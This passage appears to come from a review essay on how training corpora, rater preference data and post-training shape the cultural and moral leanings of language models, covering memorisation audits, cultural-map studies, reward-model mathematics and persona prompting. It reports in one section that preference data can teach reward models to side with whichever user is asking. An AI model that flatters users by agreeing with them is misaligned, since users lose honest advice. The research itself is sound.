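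By this test, the model had memorised 46% of 2,370 food symbols and 26% of 1,002 clothing symbols. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised symbols. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing symbols.

The model also attributed symbols of well-documented cultures to other cultures, for example by describing South Koreans as wearing kimonos. A culture's symbols tended to appear more often in answers about other cultures when there were more documents on its food or clothing, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

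The 46% and 26% are shares of distinct symbols, not of the model's answers. Generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers, while memorised symbols averaged only 4% and 0.8%. The share of memorised symbols in the food answers varied widely by culture, from 42% for Mexico to none for Trinidad. For most cultures, the model usually gave a generic answer.

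Of these studies, this one comes closest to linking outputs to the make-up of a corpus, but part of the correlation comes from the method. MEMOED uses document counts to decide what the model memorised, so a culture with many documents has more chances to pass its test for memorisation. Li, Goel and colleagues searched an existing corpus and did not train a model on a different one, and their results cover one family of models.

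MEMOED covers food and clothing, and its method would be hard to extend to moral views. A search can find a dish by name, but counting mentions of a moral position would run into the same problems as counting religious identity words. MEMOED supports the narrower claim that the amount of text that mentions a culture affects what a model can recall about it. A model that cannot recall what people in a country eat is unlikely to know how they argue about divorce, though that is an inference from one kind of knowledge to another.

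### Models built for Arabic and Chinese

If the corpus determines a model's values, models trained on more Arabic or Chinese text should give different answers from American models. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this with the cultural map. Their twelve models included four from China (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Yi-6B) and AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers. They asked the ten questions in English with 30 versions of the instructions, ten each in neutral, friendly and combative tones. They then compared the results with survey data from 88 countries.

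Ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell on the self-expression side. With the neutral instructions, their average position was 0.39 map units from the one Tao and colleagues had found for GPT models. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, was closest to that GPT position, at 0.08 units.

AceGPT refused the question on national pride under every version of the instructions, so its position relative to countries could not be calculated. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This put AceGPT closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. Nguyen and Ahmad do not endorse this method, so the finding that an Arabic-trained model did not move towards Arab values rests on a position they consider unsound.

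They conclude that the Western lean is less a fact about training data than about the instrument: ten English questions, reduced to two dimensions. In support, they measured how unstable the answers are. For each model and question they calculated

$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across the 30 versions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the models' average answers. Above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about as far as the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer on homosexuality from its original one in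 25 of 29 rewordings.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found similar instability in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They changed the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which altered models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings from such tests could not be upheld.

The noise weakens claims about individual models more than it weakens the general finding. The ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from one another. If twelve models all gave nearly the same answer, far from what most countries answer, the denominator would be small and the ratio could be high even though the shared lean was real. A high ratio means that one cannot reliably say whether Qwen is more secular than GPT, but it doesn't show whether the whole group leans towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad describe that group lean as robust within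 this way of testing.

Nguyen and Ahmad's evidence against the corpus explanation is also weaker than it looks. AceGPT trained on Arabic text after its main pretraining, so most of its corpus may still be non-Arabic. The Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text but answered in English, and a bilingual model may draw mostly on English text when answering English questions. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

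The two smaller Qwen models, which are Chinese, do not look especially Western either. They scored 3.77 and 3.96 on the secular axis, above the top of the plotted map, while no American model scored above 2.11. Secular values are common in China. On the importance of religion, the one item that Jeripity Venkata matched correctly, China was almost as secular as Japan and well ahead of the United States. The two high scores could therefore reflect Chinese text. But the largest Qwen model scored −0.60 on the same axis, so neither a Western nor a Chinese reading fits all the Qwen models.

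Nguyen and Ahmad also cite a 2024 study in which Tarek Naous and colleagues swapped named entities in Arabic prompts instead of using a survey. The study found that models, including some trained only on Arabic, still favoured a Western cultural framing. English wording and the ten-question format cannot explain that result, but the Arabic training text might, since people also write in Arabic about Western films, brands and places.

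### Telling the explanations apart

Corpus skew, post-training and the survey questions could all contribute to the lean, and they predict different results in three tests.

| Test | If the corpus is responsible | If post-training is responsible | If the questions are responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same questions to a base model and the assistant made from it | The base model already leans | The lean appears or grows in the assistant | The lean depends on the wording in both |
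| Ask in other languages and formats | The lean varies with the text in each language | The lean is similar everywhere | The lean shrinks or disappears |
| Change the corpus and keep the post-training the same | Answers follow the text | Answers change little | Answers change little |

None of the audits above compares base models with their assistants, but refusals provide indirect evidence that post-training affects at least which moral questions a model will answer. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions. The web is full of opinions on both, so the refusals almost certainly come from safety training. Post-training could also make models from different countries alike, because developers train on the outputs of one another's models, as the Olmo 3 team did with Qwen3's. The people who rate answers could have a similar effect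 if developers hire them from the same places.

A base model may respond to a survey question by writing another survey question, so a researcher comparing it with the assistant trained from it has to compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The Allen Institute publishes both the base and assistant versions of its models, so researchers can make this comparison without training anything.

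Results in other languages and formats count against the idea that the English questions explain everything. Zewail and colleagues found their pattern in local languages, and Naous and colleagues found a Western framing in Arabic without using a survey. Jeripity Venkata's models gave mostly individualist advice on dilemmas. The studies measure different things (beliefs about other people, cultural references and advice), so they do not confirm one another's numbers, but a single flaw in the ten-question map could not have produced all three results.

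Changing the corpus is the most direct way to test whether it shapes a model's values. According to Aksoy, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2024 that both the languages in a model's pretraining data and the language of the prompt affect its answers to World Values Survey questions. Comparisons between existing models are hard to interpret, though, because models that differ in training language usually also differ in size, developer and post-training.

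A cleaner experiment would train copies of one small model on corpora that are identical except for the share of relevant pages that express a chosen position. The share might range from 2% to 20%, with several values in between. All the pages should be in the same language, because replacing English pages with Arabic ones would also change the subjects covered. If values follow the corpus, the base models at the two extremes should express the position in about 2% and 20% of their relevant answers. With 1,000 sampled answers from each model, a difference that large could hardly be chance. Giving every copy the same post-training would then show how much of the difference survives. The position would have to be common enough for a small model to learn it, or the experiment would measure the model's limits instead of the text's effect.

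The same design could test whether writing by people who hold a position affects a model differently from writing by outsiders who only describe it. Another copy would train on the same number of pages about the position, all by outsiders. If that copy could explain the position when asked but seldom took it in its own answers, counts of how often a corpus mentions a culture, like those in MEMOED, would be a poor guide to a model's values.

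## Whose judgements demonstrations and preference data record

Developers can use post-training to correct for skew in the corpus, because people can write new answers and judge the model's own. How much this corrects depends on whom developers hire, what they ask of them, and how far those people's judgements can move a model that has already learned from the web.

### From written instructions to rankings

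InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came just before ChatGPT, is a well-documented case. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It picked people who did well on a test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and ability to spot harmful outputs. It then trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

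The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model answers to about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model, and over 96% of the data was in English.

OpenAI asked the contractors to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, it put helpfulness first in the training data but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that the instructions changed during the project as OpenAI's idea of what it wanted to measure became clearer.

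A ranking therefore records a contractor's attempt to apply OpenAI's current standard on behalf of the stranger who typed the prompt. Contractors still had to use their own judgement about some things, such as what the stranger wanted. Ziems and colleagues note that raters' standpoints enter preference data in this way, but that managers or clients with authority over the raters often decide which values take priority.

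### How a 60/40 split becomes one answer

The reward model learns to predict these rankings. The usual method, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out, uses the same choice rule as the model of curation, here for two answers. A rater who sees $y^1$ and $y^2$ in response to prompt $x$ prefers the first with probability

$$P(y^1\succ y^2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)}+e^{r(x,y^2)}}$$

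where $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer. Only the difference between the two scores, $d$, affects the probability.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a widowed father who can no longer live alone. Answer A lists care options, and answer B treats taking him in as a duty. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. Training chooses the $d$ that minimises

$$-0.6\log\sigma(d)-0.4\log(1-\sigma(d)),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

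The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=0.6$, so the scores differ by $d=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. The reward model has recorded the 60/40 split accurately. But if the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, A will be kept whenever the language model produces both answers. A 51/49 split would have the same result, although the scores would differ by only 0.04.

Reinforcement learning against the reward model is more gradual. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the distribution that it aims for:

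$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by $1.5^{\beta}$. If the two answers start out equally likely, A's share becomes 60% at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$.

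The same formula shows what a panel of raters that mirrors the population would do to a view that 20% of people hold and the model expresses 2% of the time. If one rater in five prefers the view, its odds are divided by four at $\beta=1$, and its share falls to about 0.5%. Raising the share to 20% would take raters who preferred the view about 92% of the time. Preference training adjusts the shares that the model already has, so representative raters do not produce representative answers. (The earlier calculations on curation gave a similar result for a self-training loop.)

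A reward model also has no information about why a split occurred. Two camps with firm opposing convictions produce the same 60/40 split as a hundred people who hardly care and lean slightly towards A. In the first case, but not the second, the developer loses a moral position that somebody holds.

Finished models usually give one answer where people disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. For each dilemma, ten people chose an action and 25 models each gave advice 20 times. Where the people split about evenly, a model's 20 answers still agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models, all from different families, agreed at least 83% of the time. Ten random choices would score about 62% on this measure.

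The dilemmas concern empathy, emotional control, assertiveness and impulsiveness, not moral positions as such. The researchers also told the models to commit to one action. They tested the models' outputs, not reward models, so the uniformity could come from any stage of training.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI ran a voluntary, anonymous survey of its InstructGPT contractors' backgrounds. Of those who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The team had about 40 members, so 22% of respondents is at most nine people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that 45% of the raters on an earlier summarisation project were American and 30% Filipino.

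Raters for the other widely used datasets were recruited differently. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compare two of them. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between answers from two models. OpenAssistant, from 2023, relied on volunteers.

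| Data | Year | Who took part | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Hired raters, 45% American and 30% Filipino | Compare summaries |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 contractors, 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American | Write and rank answers under OpenAI's instructions |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers | Choose the more helpful answer, in the role of the user |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Volunteers | Write conversations |
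| Chatbot Arena | 2024 | Visitors to a public website | Vote between two models' answers |

These recruitment methods plausibly favour different people. Visitors who compare chatbots without pay are probably more interested in technology than most people in their countries, and crowdworkers need a reason to do piecework in English. But none of the last three descriptions shows how many raters were Western.

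Raters' nationality does not seem to determine which culture's moral positions a model takes on. More of the contractors surveyed for InstructGPT came from the Philippines and Bangladesh than from the United States, yet the GPT models that Yan Tao and colleagues later placed on the cultural map clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. This comparison is loose, because the 2022 survey may not describe the people who rated answers for the later models.

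A mostly non-American pool of contractors might have had little effect because OpenAI chose them by its own test and asked them to apply its own standard, mostly to requests in English from its own customers. A Bangladeshi contractor who disapproved of an answer about divorce might still have ranked it first because it was clear and did what the customer asked.

The contractors also agreed with one another fairly well, making the same choice 72.6% of the time on average. A second group from the same two companies, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI then split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. OpenAI concluded that its models had not simply fitted the preferences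 of particular raters. The result is weaker evidence about other populations, because the left-out raters were recruited in the same way.

### How much of the data concerns morals

Most requests to an assistant have little to do with right and wrong. InstructGPT's raters recorded whether an answer expressed a moral judgement, among other features. Except for four, such as whether an answer made up facts, these features appeared too rarely for OpenAI to find significant differences between models.

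Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled two of the public datasets, taking up to 50,000 examples from each. They kept the examples in which the user made at least one claim and had a language model label what the claims were about. An example could have several labels.

| Subject of the user's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| The user's own actions or work | 47.9% | 63.9% |
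| Moral or interpersonal matters | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Examples kept | 18,064 | 12,759 |

The percentages are shares of the examples that the researchers kept, not of the whole datasets. They come to roughly 2,300 moral or interpersonal examples from each dataset, or a little under 5% of a full sample of 50,000. The true share could be higher, because the filter would have removed questions that make no claim, such as whether divorce is wrong. The share of moral positions in the strict sense could be lower, because the label also covers quarrels with friends and colleagues. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture differences in values, 30.2% of the kept examples concerned moral or interpersonal matters.

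Preference data on moral questions may also teach models to agree with the user rather than to hold a moral position. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta scored how far each answer agreed with the user. On contested moral or interpersonal claims, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by 14.7 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena, but by only 3.3 in Community Alignment.

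A reward model trained on the first two could learn to side with whoever is asking. It would then agree with a user who believes that children owe their parents a home and with a user who believes the opposite, and neither would see the other's view without asking for it. The effect is modest, however, and the measurements are rough. When two other language models repeated the scoring, their judgements of which of two answers was more agreeable showed only fair to moderate agreement with the original.

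### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle tested seven open reward models by treating them as survey respondents. The 493 questions came from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. For each question, the reward model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares with the choice formula above. The smaller the distance between these shares and a group's actual answers, the better the model matched that group.

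How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. The order of groups, from most to least closely matched, varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The order was more consistent across models for income groups (0.91) and party groups (0.83) than for ethnic groups (0.3). On average, the models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and less close to some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

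If raters or web authors had simply passed on the opinions of educated, urban Westerners, one would expect a different result. The result may partly reflect the method. A reward model with no strong preferences gives every answer a similar score, so its shares are nearly flat. Flat shares are closest to those of the group whose answers are spread most evenly, and far from those of a group with firm, uniform convictions. Less educated respondents may rank well, and committed ideologues badly, because the ideologues agree more among themselves. Elle did not test this explanation.

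Elle also told the models to answer as a member of a given group, for instance by stating the person's sex or income. This hardly changed how well they matched that group, and most models did better without the instruction. The study used only American surveys for this ranking, and most of its data dates from the third quarter of 2024. Some of the seven models also learned from comparisons made by GPT-4 rather than people, so their opinions cannot all come from human raters.

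### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then train the result on comparisons. Christian and colleagues asked how much of the original model's outlook remains after this training.

They gave prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, which avoids the randomness of sampling. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, meaning individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"), and with communion, meaning close relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Over 54 wordings, the Llama reward models ranked agency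 words higher than the Gemma ones did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that one developer built with the same preference data, one on Llama and one on Gemma. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest.

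Llama and Gemma reward models also differed on words associated with moral concerns. In answers about the best things, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked those for care, loyalty and purity higher. In answers about the worst things, the results were less clear, and only care reversed as expected.

Christian and colleagues looked for the cause in the language models. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same difference in how likely they were to produce each word, both after pretraining alone and as finished assistants. The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two assistants, with identical comparisons and settings, and tested them every 1,000 steps. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

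A clear gap remained with 13,000 comparison pairs, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to reduce it. A developer can collect that many, since Olmo 3's preference stage used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs. But in a smaller test, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also preserve its values.

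This is the most important of these findings for retained human data, because it concerns whether new judgements can undo what a model learned from its corpus. In these experiments, new judgements reduced the influence of the corpus but did not reliably remove it. That influence also enters the formula for reinforcement learning twice, through $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which directly reflects the model's original leanings, and through $r$, which reflects some of the leanings of whichever model the developer used to build the reward model.

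The shortage of moral content may partly explain why a reward model's initial rankings persist. If few comparisons show a rater choosing between two views of filial duty, the data do little to correct how the model first ranked those views, and its ranking still reflects its pretraining. By this reasoning, which Christian and colleagues did not test, 100,000 general comparisons might correct how a model ranks responses by layout and length long before they corrected how it ranks views on divorce.

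The experiments show that leanings present before preference training can survive it. Corpus skew is one likely source of such leanings, but the experiments do not show that it caused the original difference between Llama and Gemma. Both models come from American companies, and the researchers did not compare the make-up of their training text. The models also differ in many other ways, including size and design. The tests measured only single words on two broad dimensions of value, and preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is very different from taking a position on euthanasia.

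### Agreement with countries before and after alignment

An earlier study compared models before and after post-training, which most audits of cultural values do not do. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied nine models from 2023, including two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and four chat models that developers had built from them. The researchers took 245 survey questions that people in each of seven countries had answered, compared each model's answers with each country's, and checked how the match with the United States changed after post-training relative to the match with the other six countries.

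After post-training, the models had moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany and Australia. Because the measure is relative, it cannot show whether the models moved toward American opinion or only away from opinion in countries such as Jordan. Still, the result suggests that post-training can add to an existing lean.

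The shift is weak evidence about raters' culture. It may not have come from preference data at all, and three of the four chat models learned from comparisons made by GPT-4. Only Llama 2 Chat used human preference data, which Meta has not published.

The demonstrations may have mattered more than the preference data. In a separate test, the models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Training Mistral on one set of demonstrations raised its accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Preference training changed accuracy much less. The test measured understanding of dialect, not values, but it shows that gaps between groups can arise before any rater compares two answers.

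The study also gives a reason not to infer a chat model's biases from those of its reward model. The Starling reward model gave higher scores to an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to come from the Middle East or Africa. On 554 Reddit questions about countries, it rated 99.4% of other countries less favourably on average than the United States. The chat model trained against it did not seem to pick up this bias. A prejudice in a reward model affects the final model only if training produces answers whose relative scores it changes.

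### Whether ratings record preferences at all

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to record, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Few preference datasets record the same person's answers to the same question asked twice, so developers rarely notice when this happens.

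Two datasets make it possible to check how consistently people rate. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations with language models, one participant gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to the same exchange, and judged that 25 had no preference behind them. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other.

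Such errors did not cancel out in PluriHarms, where the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took the majority's verdict on whether each request was harmful. Dropping the less consistent raters changed that verdict for 18.6% of requests.

There are reasons to be cautious about that figure. It comes from ratings of harm, and choosing between two answers may be easier. An appendix reports the result differently, with verdicts changing on 17 requests when only consistent raters voted and on 11 when only inconsistent raters did. With panels of five, some verdicts may change just because different people voted. The measure of consistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary over random sets of requests. It doesn't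 test whether people rate the same request the same way twice. Someone who thinks some invasions of privacy are trivial and others grave would count as inconsistent, despite holding a careful view.

If the critique is even partly right, it weakens the claim that raters' culture drives the skew. Suppose half of the answers in the 60/40 example were coin tosses. Raters would then choose A 55% of the time, and the difference in scores would shrink from 0.41 to 0.20. A would still win if the developer kept only the top-scoring answer, but in reinforcement learning the ratings would pull the model half as hard at the same $\beta$. The leanings the model learned from its corpus would then have correspondingly more influence. Hiring raters from more countries would also help less than expected, because random answers carry no information about moral views, wherever the rater lives.

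The critique does not rule out an effect of culture. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and religion explained very little of how inconsistent a PluriHarms rater was, but their model included no variable for country. It also predicted only inconsistency, and two groups can be equally inconsistent but give different ratings on average.

Culture can also affect how raters interpret their instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and each may apply that reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeat questions cannot detect this difference. The two readings could favour quite different moral advice for a grieving user or one in a family dispute, although both raters would believe they had followed the developer's instructions.

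Developers could find out how much of the variation is noise by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items again after a delay, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. With raters from several countries, a developer could then check whether national differences grow or shrink when it excludes the answers that raters did not repeat. Larger differences would mean that noise had partly hidden the raters' own moral positions, while smaller ones would mean that much of the apparent cultural difference was chance.

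## The case that retained human data is enough

Someone can accept that both training text and ratings favour some groups, and still think that keeping human text in the training data protects minority moral views. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that "as long as we don't throw away our original human datasets", developers can add model output with less fear of collapse. Extending that conclusion to moral positions takes further arguments: that a small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text, that users can ask for any standpoint they want, that post-training, not the corpus, is what narrows answers, and that collapse is slower than is commonly thought.

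### A small share of a very large corpus

A position that takes up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus has ten billion tokens of text, about as much as 75,000 novels. If the developer keeps the corpus, the same ten billion tokens return in every round, however much synthetic text is added. On this argument, the gap between 2% of the text and 20% of people hardly matters, because a model needs enough examples to learn from, and their number doesn't have to be proportionate.

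The figure of 0.1% is generous. The 2% view would reach it only if one document in twenty took a side on the question. If one document in 100,000 did, the view would have two million tokens, or about 15 novels. That may still be enough, but the amount a model needs probably depends on how unusual the position is. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small base model on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for time. One example was enough to make an image more common if the model already favoured it. An image it never used, time as a sandwich, took five to seven copies. Metaphors are very different from moral positions, but a position unlike anything else in the corpus may also need more text than a familiar one.

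A model can also be trained on plenty of text containing an answer and almost never give it. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but 36% of the students' first answers. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of the students, while the models named it 3 times in 828, although the word is certainly in their training text.

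The models also did not answer in proportion to the text. The word "potato" is about three times as frequent in general text as "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables and potato less than 1%. A sampler that followed word frequency would give the most common answer about 12% of the time, but Parikh observed 63%. Word counts are a crude measure, because they do not show how often people offer a potato as an example of a vegetable. Still, the result weakens an assumption behind much of the argument about skew, that a position's share of the answers will match its share of the text. A position's presence in the corpus makes it possible for a model to produce it, but is a poor guide to how often the model will.

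### Asking for a standpoint

If a model has learned a position but seldom volunteers it, a user can ask for it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, gave this argument its clearest form, using GPT-3. They accepted that internet users do not represent the population and proposed a correction. Let $V$ be a view and $B$ a person's background. The overall share of the view is

$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

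A skewed corpus gives the wrong $P(B)$ because people of some backgrounds write more than others. The model may still have learned $P(V\mid B)$, which is what people of each background tend to think. If so, a researcher can take the backgrounds from a representative survey, prompt the model with each one, and recover the population's views without changing any training data. In the running example, suppose the model writes as a member of the group 2% of the time and expresses the view whenever it does. Prompting it to write as a member 20% of the time would raise the view to 20% of its responses.

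They called this silicon sampling and tested it on American elections. For each respondent in a national survey, they wrote a first-person description that included race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, then compared GPT-3's probabilities for the two main candidates. The model's choice matched the respondent's in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although its training text ended in 2019. The correlations, estimated with a method for binary choices, were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94.

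This test was favourable because the descriptions included party and ideology, which predict most people's votes, and because American elections are among the best-documented subjects in English. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, the match in 2020 was 53%, barely better than chance, with a correlation of 0.02. Argyle and colleagues limited their claims to American politics and said that researchers must check each new subject and group.

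*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether prompts could steer the five GPT models it had placed on the cultural map. Each model answered the same questions again after being told to respond as an average person born and living in one of 107 countries and territories. The average distance between the model's position and the country's survey position fell for every model.

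| Model | Average distance without a country | With the country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming Jordan in the prompt cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordanian values from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 19% to 29% of countries, depending on the model, naming the country did not improve the match or made it worse. GPT-4o's default answers were close to Finnish values, at a distance of 0.20, and telling it to answer as a Finn raised the distance to 2.43.

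Those models are now several generations old, but more recent studies show the same mixed pattern. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country also helps open-weight models on average, but that automatically optimised prompts still fail for some countries. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis of the European Social Survey in which a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of simulating respondents with GPT-5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

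A country prompt also asks for the average person, so a model could score well on the map while leaving out every Jordanian minority.

Prompts that name something other than a country may leave a model's default cultural leaning in place. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five open-weight models to answer as members of 234 occupations. The occupations shifted the answers, but within a broadly Western-leaning part of the cultural map. Answers for religious occupations moved towards traditional values but were still closest to those of the English-speaking countries.

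### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

The formula for silicon sampling works only if the model has learned $P(V\mid B)$ from people of background $B$. Much of the text that names a group comes from outsiders, and authors rarely state their own identity. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether a model told to take on an identity sounds more like a member of that group or an outsider imitating one. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 American identities. Some answered questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered the same questions while taking on each identity.

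When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models playing a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On opinion questions, such as views on immigration, the counts out of 48 were 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people, but only 15 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", an answer a sighted person might well imagine.

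The effect varied by group and disappeared when models judged whether a phrase was toxic. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is strongest for groups that outsiders comment on more than members do. As support for this, prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" brought the answers closer to members' own, though they still differed. The corpus does seem to contain members' text, but prompting with a label is a poor way to draw on it.

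They also argue that models flatten groups because the training objective rewards likely text. That explanation is doubtful, because the objective is lowest when a model gives every answer its true share, as in the fixed-point argument. A perfect learner would therefore keep the disagreements within a group. Limited capacity, low sampling temperature and post-training are more likely causes. Raising the temperature reduced the flattening but did not remove it.

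Where members of a group have written little, a model has to rely on other sources to represent their views. The errors that Zewail and colleagues found in estimates for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa suggest that models often rely on stereotypes. Asking for something unusual does not avoid this. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. A request for an unusual view of marriage may likewise produce the best-known unusual view.

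Most users probably never steer at all. Someone who asks what to do about a widowed father has no reason to name a faith unless she already suspects that the answer reflects a particular standpoint. If one user in a hundred asked as a member of the group and always got the 2% view, its share of relevant answers would rise only to just under 3%. If developers trained the next model on those answers, it would learn the view at about that share, whatever the earlier model could have produced on request.

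### Where answers narrow

Defenders of the human text can also point out that assistants give much more uniform answers than base models do. If post-training causes this narrowing, the human text may not be the problem. Three relevant studies from 2026 measured different things.

| | Peter and colleagues | Fortier and colleagues | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Best solutions to climate change, and to poverty and homelessness | 100 open-ended requests, and metaphors on five subjects | One-word examples of 96 categories |
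| Measure | How often each topic comes up | How alike the answers are, and which image dominates | How often a model gives the answer that most models give |
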